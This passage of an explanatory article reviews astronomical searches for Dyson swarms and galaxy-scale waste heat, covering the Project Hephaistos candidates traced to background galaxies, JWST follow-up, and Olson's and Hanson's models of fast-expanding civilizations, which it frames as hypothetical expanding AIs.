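| No clear sign of youth, strong variability, a bad distance or an extended shape | 5,137 |
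| Infrared signal more than 3.5 times the noise in both bands | 368 |
| No visible problem in the images | 7 |

Of the 368 stars that reached the last step, 328 were blends, in which light from a neighboring object had contaminated the WISE measurement.

All seven remaining candidates, labeled A to G, are red dwarfs. Their fitted swarms have temperatures of about 100 to 275 K and covering fractions of about 0.07 to 0.17. (For candidate F, the 2024 paper gave a covering fraction of only 0.03, and a later paper from the project gives 0.17.)

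Dust around these stars could produce the same glow, but it would have to be an unusual case. The only red dwarfs known to have debris disks this bright also emit red hydrogen light, a sign that gas is falling onto a young star. A team led by Andreas Korn and including Zackrisson looked for this light with the Nordic Optical Telescope on La Palma and published the results in 2026. They took spectra of stars A and D, and of H, I and J, which had failed the 2024 noise test. Only star I showed hydrogen emission, and it was about as weak as that of an ordinary active red dwarf used for comparison. The masses, sizes and temperatures of all ten stars were also normal. The stars seemed ordinary apart from their infrared light, which raised the possibility that this light came from something else.

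### Galaxies hiding behind the stars

WISE blurs a point of light into a spot about 6.5 arcseconds wide at 12 micrometers and 12 arcseconds wide at 22 micrometers. An arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree. If a galaxy appears a few arcseconds from a red dwarf, the two can easily look like a single object in WISE images.

Most such galaxies would also be visible in ordinary images, but a rare kind called a hot dust-obscured galaxy, or hot DOG, might not be. Thick dust around the giant black hole at its center absorbs most of the visible light and glows at the same wavelengths as a swarm would. A red dwarf in front of a hot DOG would therefore look like a normal star with a partial swarm.

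In 2024 Tongtian Ren, Michael Garrett and Andrew Siemion found radio sources near candidates A, B and G. Red dwarfs rarely produce steady radio emission strong enough to detect, but the surroundings of giant black holes often do. Sharper radio observations in 2025 showed that the source near G was an active galactic nucleus more than 5 arcseconds from the star. Andrew Blain had already estimated that hot dust-obscured galaxies (hot DOGs) were common enough to explain all seven candidates.

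In 2024, the Hephaistos team concluded that background galaxies could explain only a minority of the candidates. Zackrisson and colleagues describe the mistake in another 2026 paper. They put the chance of a suitable galaxy lying within 3.25 arcseconds of a given star at about 1.2 in 100,000. In 2024, the team applied this chance only to the roughly 200,000 stars detected in both long-wavelength bands, which gives two or three alignments. But some of those stars may have been bright enough for WISE to detect only because there was a galaxy behind them. The calculation should therefore include all 5 million stars, which gives about 60 alignments.

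The other tests would have removed many of those 60 galaxies, so fewer false candidates should have survived. Explaining all seven candidates would require at least one very red, compact galaxy for every two square degrees of sky. Surveys of brighter hot DOGs have found only about one per 30 square degrees. Fainter ones should be more common, and Zackrisson and colleagues think there could be enough of them, but nobody has counted them directly.

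The positions of the infrared sources provide more direct evidence. In *Archival Diagnostics for Potential Background Contaminants of Project Hephaistos Dyson Sphere Candidates*, Ren, Garrett and colleagues (2026) calculated where each star was when WISE observed it and measured how far the center of the infrared light was from that position. For B, the light at 12 micrometers was centered 2.7 arcseconds from the star but only half an arcsecond from the radio source. For C, the center was 3.8 arcseconds from the star and 0.4 arcseconds from a faint object that a sky survey had classified as a probable galaxy.

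The case for a galaxy depends mainly on finding a faint object where the infrared light was centered. A large offset alone would not have been enough. Ren and colleagues made the same measurements for 155 ordinary red dwarfs and found that WISE's positions at 12 micrometers were often off by two or three arcseconds, so C's offset was unremarkable.

Candidates D, E, F and I showed no convincing sign of contamination and had no radio sources. But Ren and colleagues found radio detections for only 12 of the 144 known hot dust-obscured galaxies (hot DOGs) they checked, so a galaxy could easily lie behind a candidate without appearing in a radio survey.

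### What the James Webb Space Telescope found

The James Webb Space Telescope (JWST) observed D and E in July and September 2025, with images sharp enough to separate objects an arcsecond apart. A swarm with the temperature and covering fraction fitted to either star would lie within about one Earth–Sun distance of the star. Both stars are more than 650 light-years away, so such a swarm would appear less than a hundredth of an arcsecond wide, and JWST would have shown its heat coming from the same point as the starlight.

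Zackrisson and colleagues found a separate galaxy about an arcsecond from each of the two stars, D and E. At 5.6 micrometers, the stars supplied about 80% of the light. At 15 micrometers, D supplied about 2% and E about 10%, and the galaxies supplied the rest.

The spectra confirmed that the galaxies were far in the background. The expansion of the universe had stretched the light from D's galaxy by 92% (a redshift of 0.92) and the light from E's by 41% (a redshift of 0.41). The light had been traveling for roughly seven billion years from D's galaxy and four billion from E's. D's galaxy looks much like a hot dust-obscured galaxy, or hot DOG, while E's seems to be forming stars rapidly behind a lot of dust.

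The result is clearer for D, where the team could measure the star separately at 10 micrometers and found it as faint as a bare red dwarf should be. For E, a bright part of the galaxy overlaps the star at that wavelength. WISE also recorded about three times as much light from E at 22 micrometers as JWST's spectrum implies, and the team has not fully explained the difference. They suspect that some of the galaxy's light fell outside the area they measured, or that they subtracted the background inaccurately. Neither problem is a reason to propose a swarm again, since the galaxy accounts for the infrared light that JWST detected.

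Before these observations, D and E were among the candidates with the least evidence of a background galaxy. We should therefore be cautious about F and I, whose archival images also show nothing suspicious. The table shows each candidate's status as of late 2026.

| Candidate | Fitted temperature | Fitted covering fraction | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 138 K | 0.08 | Radio source about 1.3 arcseconds away | Probably a background galaxy |
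| B | 275 K | 0.07 | Infrared light centered on a radio source | Very probably a background galaxy |
| C | 187 K | 0.14 | Infrared light centered on a faint object | Very probably a background galaxy |
| D | 178 K | 0.16 | JWST images and spectrum | Background galaxy |
| E | 180 K | 0.08 | JWST images and spectrum | Background galaxy |
| F | 176 K | 0.17 | No other source found | Unexplained |
| G | 100 K | 0.13 | Sharp radio images | Background galaxy |
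| H | 130 K | 0.10 | Faint object nearby, but not at the infrared center | Unclear |
| I | 99 K | 0.15 | No other source found; weak infrared signal | Unexplained |
| J | 114 K | 0.06 | Two faint objects nearby; weak infrared signal | Unclear |

The JWST program also includes A, but not F or I. So F is the only one of the original seven with no identified or suspected galaxy behind it. Zackrisson and colleagues now consider background galaxies the leading explanation for all ten.

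### A new source in September 2026

A later search, Dyson Atlas, surveyed 20.8 million stars and found another unexplained source, the star described by Torlakcik. Its infrared glow equals about 2.2% of the star's light. At 12 micrometers, the source is 4.65 times as bright as the star alone should be. The excess appears in all 16 WISE images taken over about 30 hours, so a single faulty image cannot be responsible.

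Torlakcik also tested whether the infrared light could come from a known star 6.1 arcseconds from the target. A model that assigned all the light to that star fitted the images very badly, and the best fit with both stars assigned about 98% of it to the target's position. The measured center of the light was 0.065 arcseconds from the target star. This is a much closer match than for any of the Hephaistos candidates at that wavelength, but it does not rule out a hidden galaxy.

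Torlakcik tried 5,125 combinations of galaxy type, distance and dust to see which could produce the glow. All but 1,272 were ruled out because they would have made the object too bright at some other wavelength. Radio and X-ray surveys detected nothing, which is evidence against the more conspicuous kinds of active galaxy but not against a quiet or heavily obscured one.

Torlakcik's models fit best with a hidden galaxy 0.1 to 0.22 arcseconds from the star. At the galaxy density used in the 2024 Hephaistos argument, about one of the 20.8 million stars should have a galaxy within 0.22 arcseconds. The new source is about four times as bright at 12 micrometers as candidate D, and galaxies that bright are rarer, so the expected number is probably well below one. A chance alignment is still plausible, but warm dust from a recent collision seems at least as good an explanation. Images as sharp as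 those of D and E could reveal a galaxy unless the alignment was extremely close, and a spectrum could show the features of rock dust or a galaxy's redshift.

### How common could swarms still be?

*Project Hephaistos I* (2022) gives the clearest upper limits because it counts every star that looks like a swarm as a possible swarm. The table shows its upper limits on the share of stars with swarms at 300 K.

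| Maximum distance | Stars in sample | Covering fraction at least 0.1 | At least 0.5 | At least 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 326 light-years | 266,000 | 0.66% | 0.019% | 0.0018% |
| 980 light-years | 5.2 million | 4.8% | 0.048% | 0.0086% |
| 3,260 light-years | 59 million | 13% | 0.10% | 0.021% |
| 16,300 light-years | 290 million | 16% | 0.71% | 0.083% |

The limits weaken with distance because WISE does not detect many faint stars and because the larger samples contain more young, dusty stars. The limits depend less on temperature for nearly complete swarms. Within 326 light-years, fewer than one star in 10,000 could have a swarm with a covering fraction above about 0.75 at any temperature from 100 to 1,000 K. For covering fractions below 0.01, the study sets no useful limit at any temperature.

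The limit of 0.0018% comes from the five young stars in nebulae. If we discount them, the search found no nearly complete swarms among 266,000 stars. If we should expect three, the earlier formula gives a 5% chance of finding none, so probably fewer than about one star in 89,000 has such a swarm.

A star completely hidden by its swarm would be missing from Gaia's catalog, so the Hephaistos searches would never have considered it. We still depend on IRAS to find these swarms. Carrigan estimated that the satellite could have detected a complete swarm around a Sun-like star out to about 1,000 light-years, a region with about a million such stars. Even if all 16 of Carrigan's interesting sources were such swarms, only about one in 60,000 of these stars would have one. Red dwarfs are much dimmer, so IRAS could have detected complete swarms around them only at much shorter distances.

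The 2024 search does not give a similar limit because its tests could have removed real swarms:

- **Faint swarms** would have failed the tests for infrared brightness. At 22 micrometers, six of the seven candidates had signals no more than five times the noise, close to the cutoff of 3.5.
- **Sparse swarms** had no matching model, because the initial models all had covering fractions of at least 0.1. The new source's fraction is about 0.02.
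- **Swarms with an unusual spectrum** might have matched none of the models, which assumed a single temperature and no dust. An AI still taking planets apart could have such a swarm.
- **Very large collectors** could have made the star flicker, and the search rejected strongly variable stars because many of them are young.
- **Swarms in crowded places** could have looked like blends or nebulae. The search also rejected stars with unreliable distances, many of which have a companion star.

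Nobody has reported how many simulated swarms would pass all these steps if someone added them to the data, so we can't derive a reliable limit from the seven candidates.

Even the weaker limits are strong evidence against an AI that has filled our part of the Galaxy with warm, nearly complete swarms. Such an AI would have covered most of the stars around us, but at most 0.083% of the stars in the largest sample could have swarms at 300 K that block 90% of their light. The searches are much weaker evidence against AIs that build one swarm and stop. The strictest limit in the table still allows up to one star in 55,000 to have a nearly complete swarm, which would amount to almost two million swarms in a galaxy of 100 billion stars.

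## Have searches found galaxies that have been taken over?

No search has found a galaxy whose starlight an AI, or anyone else, appears to be using. This is better evidence against expansion than the lack of swarms around nearby stars, because the Milky Way is only one galaxy and we might not exist if an AI had already taken it over. Other galaxies give us many more chances to see an expansion, and one successful expander could alter billions of stars in a galaxy.

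Griffith, Wright and colleagues (2015), in *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies. III*, apply Hart's argument to whole galaxies. If expansion fills a galaxy quickly compared with the galaxy's age, nearly every galaxy should be either untouched or full. Even at a thousandth of the speed of light, an expansion would cross a galaxy like ours in about 100 million years, which is 1% of a 10-billion-year age. If Hart was wrong and expansion usually stalls, our own Galaxy could contain many separate swarms, so Griffith and colleagues recommend searching both our Galaxy and others. They also think that anyone able to surround a star could probably reach the next one. Our most distant spacecraft would have to travel a few thousand times as far to cover the distance to the nearest star, while our solar panels would have to cover about 10¹⁷ times as much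 area to surround the Sun.

### Missing starlight

The first search looked for missing light instead of heat. Astronomers can estimate a galaxy's mass from the speeds of its stars, and then use its mass and size to estimate how bright it should be. If swarms intercepted three-quarters of the starlight, the galaxy would look 1.5 magnitudes too faint, but its stars would move as fast as before. *Placing a limit on star-fed Kardashev type III civilisations* (Annis, 1999) reported no such galaxies in a sample of 137, though Griffith and colleagues count 163. The test can find only large losses, because galaxies of the same mass naturally differ in brightness. It doesn't depend on what happens to the energy, so it would work even if an AI stored the energy or gave off its heat at a temperature that infrared telescopes can't detect.

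### The fifty reddest suspects

Griffith and colleagues searched about a thousand times as many galaxies with WISE, the infrared telescope whose data later yielded the Hephaistos candidates. They began with 202,851 sources that looked extended at 12 micrometers and lay away from the plane of the Milky Way. After they removed image flaws, nebulae and stars, about 31,000 red sources remained. They estimate that the search covered about 100,000 galaxies, including those that were not among the red sources but would have been if swarms had filled them.

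They then modeled each source as an old, dust-free galaxy plus waste heat at a single temperature. This model counts the glow of any real dust as waste heat, so it gives an upper limit on the share of starlight that swarms could be using. The limit exceeded 50% for 50 galaxies and 85% for none. These percentages assume that the heat comes from intercepted starlight. If an AI left the stars uncovered and used some other energy source, it could be using up to γ/(1 − γ) times the power of the galaxy's stars, where γ is the measured share. For γ = 0.85, that is 5.7 times.

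Most of the 50 seem to have ordinary explanations. The galaxy with the highest share, NGC 4355, has a dusty center that astronomers have studied extensively. Another is Arp 220, where a collision between galaxies set off a famous burst of star formation. Griffith and colleagues presumed that all 50 were natural but said they had not rigorously verified this.

Radio observations provide a further check. Massive young stars heat dust, which glows in the infrared, and star formation also produces radio waves, so the two kinds of emission normally rise together. Swarms would add infrared without adding much radio. According to *Searching for Kardashev Type III civilisations from High q-Value Sources* (2021), a galaxy full of them should have very red infrared colors, unusually little visible light for its infrared brightness, and a high value of

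q = log₁₀(S_IR / S_radio),

where S_IR and S_radio are its brightness in the infrared and at radio wavelengths.

Garrett (2015), in *The application of the Mid-IR radio correlation to the Ĝ sample*, compared the infrared and radio brightness of 92 of the 93 sources that Griffith and colleagues had listed as possibly turning more than 25% of their starlight into heat. For a given radio brightness, these galaxies were on average about three times as bright in the infrared as an ordinary sample (the base-10 logarithm of the infrared-to-radio ratio, q, averaged 1.35 compared with 0.87). This is expected because Griffith and colleagues had selected them for strong infrared emission. Their infrared and radio brightness still rose together, which suggests that star formation or black holes produce most of the heat.

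Nine galaxies had q above 2, including NGC 4355 and at least four others from the group above 50%. Earlier studies offered natural explanations for three of the nine: NGC 4355, NGC 1377 and IC 342. Garrett offered no explanation for the other six and recommended further observations. The test is fairly weak for a single galaxy. If swarms supplied half of a galaxy's infrared light, q would rise by only 0.3, which is less than the normal variation within the sample. So Garrett's result makes it unlikely that swarms dominate many of these galaxies, but it doesn't show that every one of the 50 is free of them.

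Griffith and colleagues also checked some "dark" galaxies, which contain hydrogen gas but no visible stars. A galaxy whose stars were all enclosed might look the same in visible light, but it should glow brightly in the infrared. They found no infrared emission from any of the dark galaxies.

### Galaxies as cold as empty space

WISE could not have detected an AI that ran its machines at a few kelvin. Lacki (2016), in *Type III Societies (Apparently) Do Not Exist*, gives two reasons why whoever took over a galaxy might prefer such low temperatures. First, colder machines are more efficient. Second, thin solar collectors would take far less material than habitats, and if nobody has to live on them, there is no particular reason to keep them at room temperature. To use most of a galaxy's light, builders would have to enclose its brightest stars, and a thick-walled habitat around a red giant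 could need as much material as a thousand Jupiters, about the mass of the star itself.

Lacki imagines a "blackbox", a galaxy filled with artificial dust made of tiny wires that act as antennas. The grains could also hold computers, and an AI, unlike a biological being, could live in them. With enough dust, heat would escape only from the galaxy's outer edge. This surface would be so large that it could radiate the heat away while being only about one kelvin warmer than the cosmic microwave background, the 2.7 K radiation left over from the early universe.

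The Planck satellite, built to map the microwave background, would have recorded a blackbox as a bright source. Lacki examined Planck's catalog of compact sources at 100 gigahertz and found none with the right spectrum. The search would have detected a blackbox as luminous as the Milky Way within about 2.3 billion light-years, a region with roughly 3 million galaxies. It would have detected whole clusters hidden in this way much farther away.

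The search found no blackboxes among about 3 million galaxies. As with nearby stars, finding none in a sample of N means that fewer than about 3/N can be hosts at 95% confidence, so blackboxes should make up fewer than one in a million galaxies. Lacki concludes that civilizations using whole galaxies essentially do not exist in the observable universe. That goes further than the data, because 3 million is a tiny fraction of the galaxies in the observable universe and the search could find only galaxies that were completely hidden and very cold.

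### Setting a maximum for 19,617 galaxies

Huang, Tao and Zhang (2026), in *WISE/CatWISE Constraints on Dysonian Waste-Heat Technosignatures in Nearby Galaxies*, calculated the most waste heat each of 19,617 galaxies could be giving off. At each of two wavelengths, 12 and 22 micrometers, they added three times the measurement error to the galaxy's brightness and assumed all of it came from machines at a single temperature. The lower of the two resulting totals was the galaxy's "flux cap".

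At 300 K, the median cap was 535 million times the Sun's power. Huang and colleagues assume that the starlight of a galaxy like the Milky Way is 30 billion times the Sun's power, so the median cap is about 1.8% of that starlight. For 95% of the galaxies, or about 18,640, the cap was no more than 21%. Dividing three by 18,640 gives their main result, that at most 0.016% of nearby galaxies could be turning more than 21% of a Milky Way's starlight into heat at 300 K.

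Curtis and colleagues object to this method for several reasons:

- A cap cannot distinguish swarms from stars, dust or a black hole, so the method can never detect a swarm or identify a candidate.
- The percentages use the Milky Way's starlight instead of each galaxy's own. A galaxy a tenth as bright with the median cap could be using 18% of its light.
- The search removed galaxies with the infrared colors of starbursts or active black holes, and a galaxy full of swarms could have the same colors.

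Treating all the infrared light as waste heat at least makes each cap cautious. The more serious problem is how Huang and colleagues get from the caps to the limit of 0.016%. They were certain to find no hosts among the 18,640 galaxies they counted, because a galaxy that really gave off more than 21% as waste heat would have a cap above 21% and be left out of that group. Only the other 980 or so galaxies could be hosts, and the highest cap among them is 48 billion Suns, more than all the starlight of the assumed Milky Way.

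Huang and colleagues attribute the high caps to ordinary dust, which is probably right. But the limit of 0.016% holds only if dust explains the high caps of all 980 galaxies. Without that assumption, the caps show only that no more than about 5% of the sample exceeds the threshold. Huang and colleagues also report that putting the starburst and black hole galaxies back in barely changes the limit, but this is little reassurance because they again count only galaxies whose caps are below the threshold.

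### Modeling 129 galaxies in detail

Curtis and colleagues tried to account for all the light from each of 129 nearby galaxies, using brightness measurements in 24 bands from the ultraviolet to 24 micrometers. Their model included each galaxy's stars, gas, dust and central black hole. They fitted the model to every galaxy twice, once with swarms and once without.

The method's sensitivity was tested by adding the effects of imaginary 300 K swarms to the data for the 129 galaxies. Each galaxy was tested with 11 covering fractions, from zero to 50%, for a total of 1,419 tests. The fits recovered the covering fractions well, though they tended to underestimate them slightly, and produced no false detections.

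A model with swarms will nearly always fit a little better because it has two more adjustable numbers, the covering fraction and the temperature. Curtis and colleagues corrected for this with a standard score,

BIC = k ln n − 2 ln L,

where k is the number of adjustable quantities, n is the number of measurements, and L is the probability of the data under the best-fitting version of the model. A lower score is better. With 24 measurements, adding swarms costs 2 ln 24 = 6.4 points. Curtis and colleagues counted a detection only if swarms still improved the score by more than 8, which means that they had to make the data about 1,300 times as probable.

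None of the 129 galaxies came close to providing convincing evidence of swarms. The best candidate was Markarian 273, a pair of merging galaxies. Adding swarms to the model made its data about eight times as probable, but that improvement was too small to justify the extra parameters, so the model without swarms still scored better.

The limits are strictest for quiet galaxies, which have little dust and form few new stars. Among 29 such galaxies without a dominant active black hole, the median upper limit on the covering fraction was 0.3%. About half of all 129 galaxies had limits of 5% or less. For the few with bright, dusty black holes, swarms could be using 50 to 70% of the starlight.

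The limits for quiet galaxies are lower than the covering fractions at which the method reliably detects swarms, because a detection also requires astronomers to explain where the heat comes from. A quiet galaxy with almost no infrared glow can't contain many warm swarms. If it did glow, the model without swarms could often explain the heat by adding a dusty black hole or a recent burst of star formation. The method detected imaginary swarms in half the elliptical galaxies only at covering fractions of 4 to 5%. In dusty spiral galaxies, it detected half the imaginary swarms only at about 20%.

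### Why the strictest limits cover so few galaxies

We can still learn little about how common takeovers are from a search that can detect a small amount of heat in each galaxy. If 1% of galaxies contained swarms, there would be a 27% chance that none of the 129 galaxies searched would have one. Curtis and colleagues also allowed for swarms that their method would have missed. At a covering fraction of 25%, they detected the imaginary swarms in 112 galaxies, so fewer than 2.6% of similar galaxies should have such swarms. At 5%, they detected the imaginary swarms in only 19, which raises the limit to 14.6%.

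The table compares the searches. The limits for the first three use the 3/N rule.

| Search | Galaxies | Temperature of waste heat | Share of starlight used | Most galaxies that could be hosts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing starlight, 1999 | 137 | Any | Over 75% | 2.2% |
| WISE survey, 2015 | About 100,000 | About 100–600 K | Over 85% | 0.003% |
| Planck search, 2016 | About 3 million | About 1 K above the microwave background | All | 0.0001% |
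| Flux caps, 2026 | 19,617 | 300 K | Over 21% of the Milky Way's | 0.016%, if the 980 with high caps are natural |
| Detailed models, 2026 | 129 | 300 K | 25% | 2.6% |
| Detailed models, 2026 | 129 | 300 K | 5% | 14.6% |

Repeating the detailed modeling for 100,000 galaxies would be difficult, partly because most lack the necessary measurements. When Curtis and colleagues used only the 14 bands available from wide surveys, they could no longer reliably detect covering fractions below 15% in any type of galaxy.

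For an AI that uses nearly all of a galaxy's starlight, the most important limit is the WISE survey's, which is three takeovers per 100,000 galaxies. If each galaxy had produced a thousand technological species early enough for us to see the results, fewer than one species in about 33 million could have led to a complete takeover with warm swarms. If each galaxy had produced only one species, the limit would be one in 33,000. These limits apply to expanders of every kind.

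### What the searches could have missed

The searches could easily miss an AI that covered only dim stars, a strategy Lacki considers in *Sunscreen* (2018). Lacki roughly estimates that stars brighter than the Sun supply about 97% of the Milky Way's light, so an AI could surround all the others and intercept only about 3%. The WISE survey would not have noticed this. The limits for quiet galaxies are low enough to rule it out in many of them if the swarms were warm, but swarms around faint stars could easily be cold. A complete swarm at Earth's distance from a red dwarf would be at only 111 K (see the earlier table of temperatures).

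**Partial settlement** is also hard to exclude. If an expansion stopped 5,000 light-years from its origin in a disk 100,000 light-years across, it would cover about 1% of the disk's area. In most spirals, the glow of dust would hide its heat in measurements of the whole galaxy. Richard Carrigan proposed looking for "Fermi bubbles", dark regions that grow as a civilization encloses more stars. Curtis and colleagues think we are unlikely to see one growing, because a successful expansion would soon fill the galaxy. A bubble that had stopped growing could last much longer.

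Astronomers can search nearby galaxies one small region at a time. Curtis and colleagues imagine an astronomer in the Large Magellanic Cloud, a small neighbor of the Milky Way, who uses their method on the stars around the Sun. WISE would blur about a thousand stars into one spot with the light of 500 Suns. The astronomer could detect swarms only if they intercepted between 15 and 100 Suns' worth of that light. A complete swarm around the Sun would be too faint, but one around Sirius, about 25 times as luminous, might be detectable. So even in the nearest galaxies, an AI that enclosed only its own Sun-like star would go unnoticed.

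**Cool structures** fall between the temperature ranges of the infrared and microwave searches. Curtis and colleagues give limits only for swarms above 100 K, while Lacki's search covers galaxies within a few degrees of absolute zero. Swarms at 20 to 50 K would be about as warm as natural dust, and those below about 25 K would give off almost nothing in any of the 24 bands. A galaxy with half its starlight hidden behind such swarms would look like an ordinary galaxy with half as many stars. The motions of its stars could reveal the missing light, but Annis's test was sensitive only to losses of about 75% or more.

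A swarm's temperature also affects whether astronomers can find it in a dusty galaxy. In a further test on 15 galaxies, Curtis and colleagues found that swarms at 100 or 600 K were nearly undetectable in spirals and irregular galaxies until they covered about half the starlight. At 300 K, the method found 80% of them when they covered 25% of the starlight. An AI might therefore escape detection without trying to hide, if it chose a different temperature for engineering reasons.

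**Distant galaxies** have barely been searched for warm swarms. The WISE survey included only galaxies large enough on the sky to look extended. Galaxies farther away look like points, which are easy to confuse with dusty stars or with the kind of obscured galaxy that misled the Hephaistos team. We also see even the nearer galaxies as they were in the past. Half of Huang and colleagues' galaxies are more than about 280 million light-years away, so an AI could have taken over any of those 100 million years ago and the galaxy would still look untouched from Earth.

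## Would we see a fast expansion before it reached us?

An AI that had taken over a distant galaxy might keep going, and if its probes travelled almost as fast as light, they would arrive soon after the first evidence that it existed. Suppose an expansion began 100 million light-years away. Its light takes 100 million years to get here. An expansion front moving at half the speed of light takes 200 million, so astronomers would have 100 million years in which to notice it. At 99% of the speed of light the front takes 101 million years, and the warning shrinks to one million. For a front that starts d light-years away and moves at a fraction v of the speed of light, the warning in years is

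d(1/v − 1).

A million years is still about three times as long as our species has existed, but few species would happen to have telescopes during a period that short.

The approaching front would also appear to move faster than light. Its light has less distance to cover as it gets nearer, so we would see the whole journey in less time than it took. A front moving at 99% of the speed of light would seem to cross 100 million light-years in a million years.

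### How much an empty sky rules out

Now consider all the expansions that began T years ago. We can see those that started within T light-years of us, but the fronts of those within vT light-years have already arrived. Volume grows with the cube of distance, so the share of the volume reached by the light but not yet by the front is

1 − v³.

The physicist S. Jay Olson uses this factor in a series of models. In *Expanding cosmological civilizations on the back of an envelope* (2018), Olson takes the region whose light has reached us and subtracts the part that must have been free of expanders, since otherwise they would already be here. The factor also holds in an expanding universe if the probes keep a constant speed relative to the galaxies they pass. Coasting probes would gradually slow relative to those galaxies, so they would have to refuel on the way to maintain their speed.

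If expanders arise at random and have filled a fraction h of the universe, an observer in the unfilled part sees none of them with probability

(1 − h)^(1/v³ − 1).

| Speed (share of light speed) | Warning from 100 million light-years | Volume reached by light but not by the front | Chance of seeing nothing if half the universe is full |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 900 million years | 99.9% | Practically zero |
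| 0.5 | 100 million years | 87.5% | 0.8% |
| 0.8 | 25 million years | 49% | 52% |
| 0.9 | 11 million years | 27% | 77% |
| 0.99 | 1 million years | 3% | 98% |

An empty sky is strong evidence against slow expanders but weak evidence against fast ones. Compared with a universe that has no expanders, it makes a universe half filled by expanders moving at half the speed of light 128 times less credible. If the expanders move at 99% of the speed of light, the half-filled universe becomes only 2% less credible. Even if they had filled nine-tenths of the universe, an observer in the remaining tenth would have a 93% chance of seeing none of them.

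### Olson's growing domains

*Homogeneous cosmology with aggressively expanding civilizations* (Olson, 2014) introduced the first of these models. In it, expanders arise at random places and each fills a growing sphere, like steam bubbles in boiling water. The main unknowns are the expansion speed v and the appearance rate, which is the number of new expanders per unit of volume per billion years. Olson ties the timing to the number of Earthlike planets between 4.5 and 6 billion years old, which makes expanders very rare until the universe is about 7.5 billion years old. The overall rate is uncertain by many orders of magnitude.

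Olson (2015), in *Estimates for the number of visible galaxy-spanning civilizations*, narrows down how common expanders could be by comparing when humanity arrived with when other species at our stage would arrive. With no expanders, the average such species would appear 14.9 billion years after the Big Bang, so we would be slightly early at 13.75 billion. Expanders would make that average earlier, because no new species can arise in an untouched galaxy once expanders have taken every galaxy. The more common expanders are, the earlier this cutoff comes and the later we seem to have arrived. Olson assumes that we are not extreme latecomers, applying the self-sampling assumption, one of two rival rules for reasoning from the fact that one exists.

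The table gives the number of expanding domains that should be visible from Earth with telescopes of unlimited sensitivity. The second column follows from the formula above.

| Humanity's arrival | Universe already full | v = 0.1 | v = 0.3 | v = 0.5 | v = 0.7 | v = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the average time | 3% | 35 | 1.2 | 0.24 | 0.07 | 0.01 |
| One standard deviation late | 37% | 450 | 16 | 3.2 | 0.86 | 0.17 |
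| Two standard deviations late | 82% | 1,700 | 60 | 12 | 3.2 | 0.61 |

If we arrived at the average time, we should expect to see a domain only if expanders are limited to about 30% of the speed of light or less. The speeds that Armstrong and Sandberg calculated for probes between galaxies start at 50%. Olson also added gamma-ray bursts, which can sterilize planets and were more common in the past. Even an unrealistically severe version of this effect raised the expected number of visible domains only from 0.24 to 0.75 for expansion at half the speed of light.

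In these models, fast travel can hide expanding AIs, but they must still be rare. Olson gives a typical rate of one new expander per billion years in a sphere with a radius of about 5 billion light-years, which contains perhaps a hundred million large galaxies. If expanders were much more common, they would already have filled nearly all of space, and it would be improbable for us to have appeared this late.

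*On the visible size and geometry of aggressively expanding civilizations* (Olson, 2015) calculates that the nearest visible domain should typically cover around 1% of the sky (about 2,000 full Moons), to within a factor of ten. It would probably be about a billion light-years away. We would see its near side at a later stage of growth than its far side, so it would not look like a sphere.

The searches described so far have hardly tested this. The WISE survey of 100,000 galaxies covered mainly nearby ones, so it bears on the slowest expanders. If they moved at a tenth of the speed of light and we had arrived two standard deviations late, their domains would cover 98% of the sky and the nearest would begin less than 100 million light-years away. Olson thinks existing observations probably rule out such cases. For more distant domains, he suggests narrow but very deep surveys in random directions.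 If domains covered 1% of the sky, about 300 of these surveys would have a 95% chance of hitting one.

A domain could be even harder to see if probes reached galaxies long before they changed them noticeably. Because the universe would expand during the delay, the visible changes could spread outward faster than light, even though the probes travel slower than light. In one of Olson's examples, the probes travel at 94% of the speed of light and take 800 million years to transform each region. The universe in this example is now 98.8% full, but the changes are visible from only 2.5% of the remaining space. The example depends on an extremely slow transformation. Self-replicating probes could fill a galaxy like ours in a few million years, and with delays that short, the effect is negligible.

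A failed search would be hard to interpret even with perfect telescopes. *Implications of a search for intergalactic civilizations on prior estimates* (2021), by Olson and Toby Ord, separates the appearance rate into the rate at which species reach our stage and the fraction q of them that go on to expand. Finding nothing could mean that either of these is small, or that expanders are fast.

### Grabby aliens

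Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, start from a similar picture but use it to explain why humanity exists so early. Their "grabby" civilizations expand at a common speed, visibly change the regions they control, prevent new grabby civilizations from arising there, and last until others displace them. The chance that one has arisen in a given region by time t, if no other has taken the region first, is

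(t/k)ⁿ.

The model therefore has three parameters: the power n, the timescale k and the expansion speed s.

**The power n** comes from the hard-steps model, the idea behind Hanson's burglar. Brandon Carter proposed the model in 1983. His paper *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007) calls a step hard if it is "against the odds within the allowed time". If a planet needs n such steps, its chance of completing them all grows as the nth power of the time available. On planets that succeed, the n steps and the time left over tend to divide the available time into n + 1 roughly equal parts. Hanson and colleagues apply this to Earth, which they think is habitable for about 5.4 billion years in total. Life took about 0.4 billion years to appear, which suggests 12.5 steps. Complex life has about 1.1 billion years left, which suggests 3.9. They settle on n = 6, with 3 to 12 as a plausible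 range.

Humanity looks very early if a planet's chance of producing a species like ours rises with the sixth power of how long the planet stays habitable. A planet that stays habitable twice as long then has 2⁶ = 64 times the chance, and about 95% of stars outlast the Sun, some by a factor of 2,000. If planets around the dimmest stars can stay habitable for over a trillion years, fewer than 1% of advanced species should have appeared by now. Even if no planet stays habitable for more than 10 billion years, the figure is at most 10.6%.

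Hanson and colleagues explain this with a deadline. Grabby civilizations will soon take most of the universe, so a species that sees an empty sky must have arisen before then. Another possible explanation is that red dwarfs are hostile to life, since they flare violently and their planets may always keep the same side toward the star. Hanson and colleagues reply that this assumes life must follow a path like Earth's. Many planets, for example, are covered in deep oceans, where most of these problems would matter much less.

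**The timescale k** is estimated from today's date, on the assumption that the present is a typical moment for a grabby civilization to be born, whether or not humanity ever becomes one. This fixes the overall birth rate to within about a factor of two.

Hanson and colleagues estimate the expansion speed s of grabby civilizations from the fact that we see none. In their simulations, these civilizations control a third to a half of the universe at the average time when a new one is born. If they expanded slowly, we should see them. Hanson and colleagues find that not seeing any counts heavily against speeds below a third of the speed of light, and they conclude that the true speed is more than half the speed of light.

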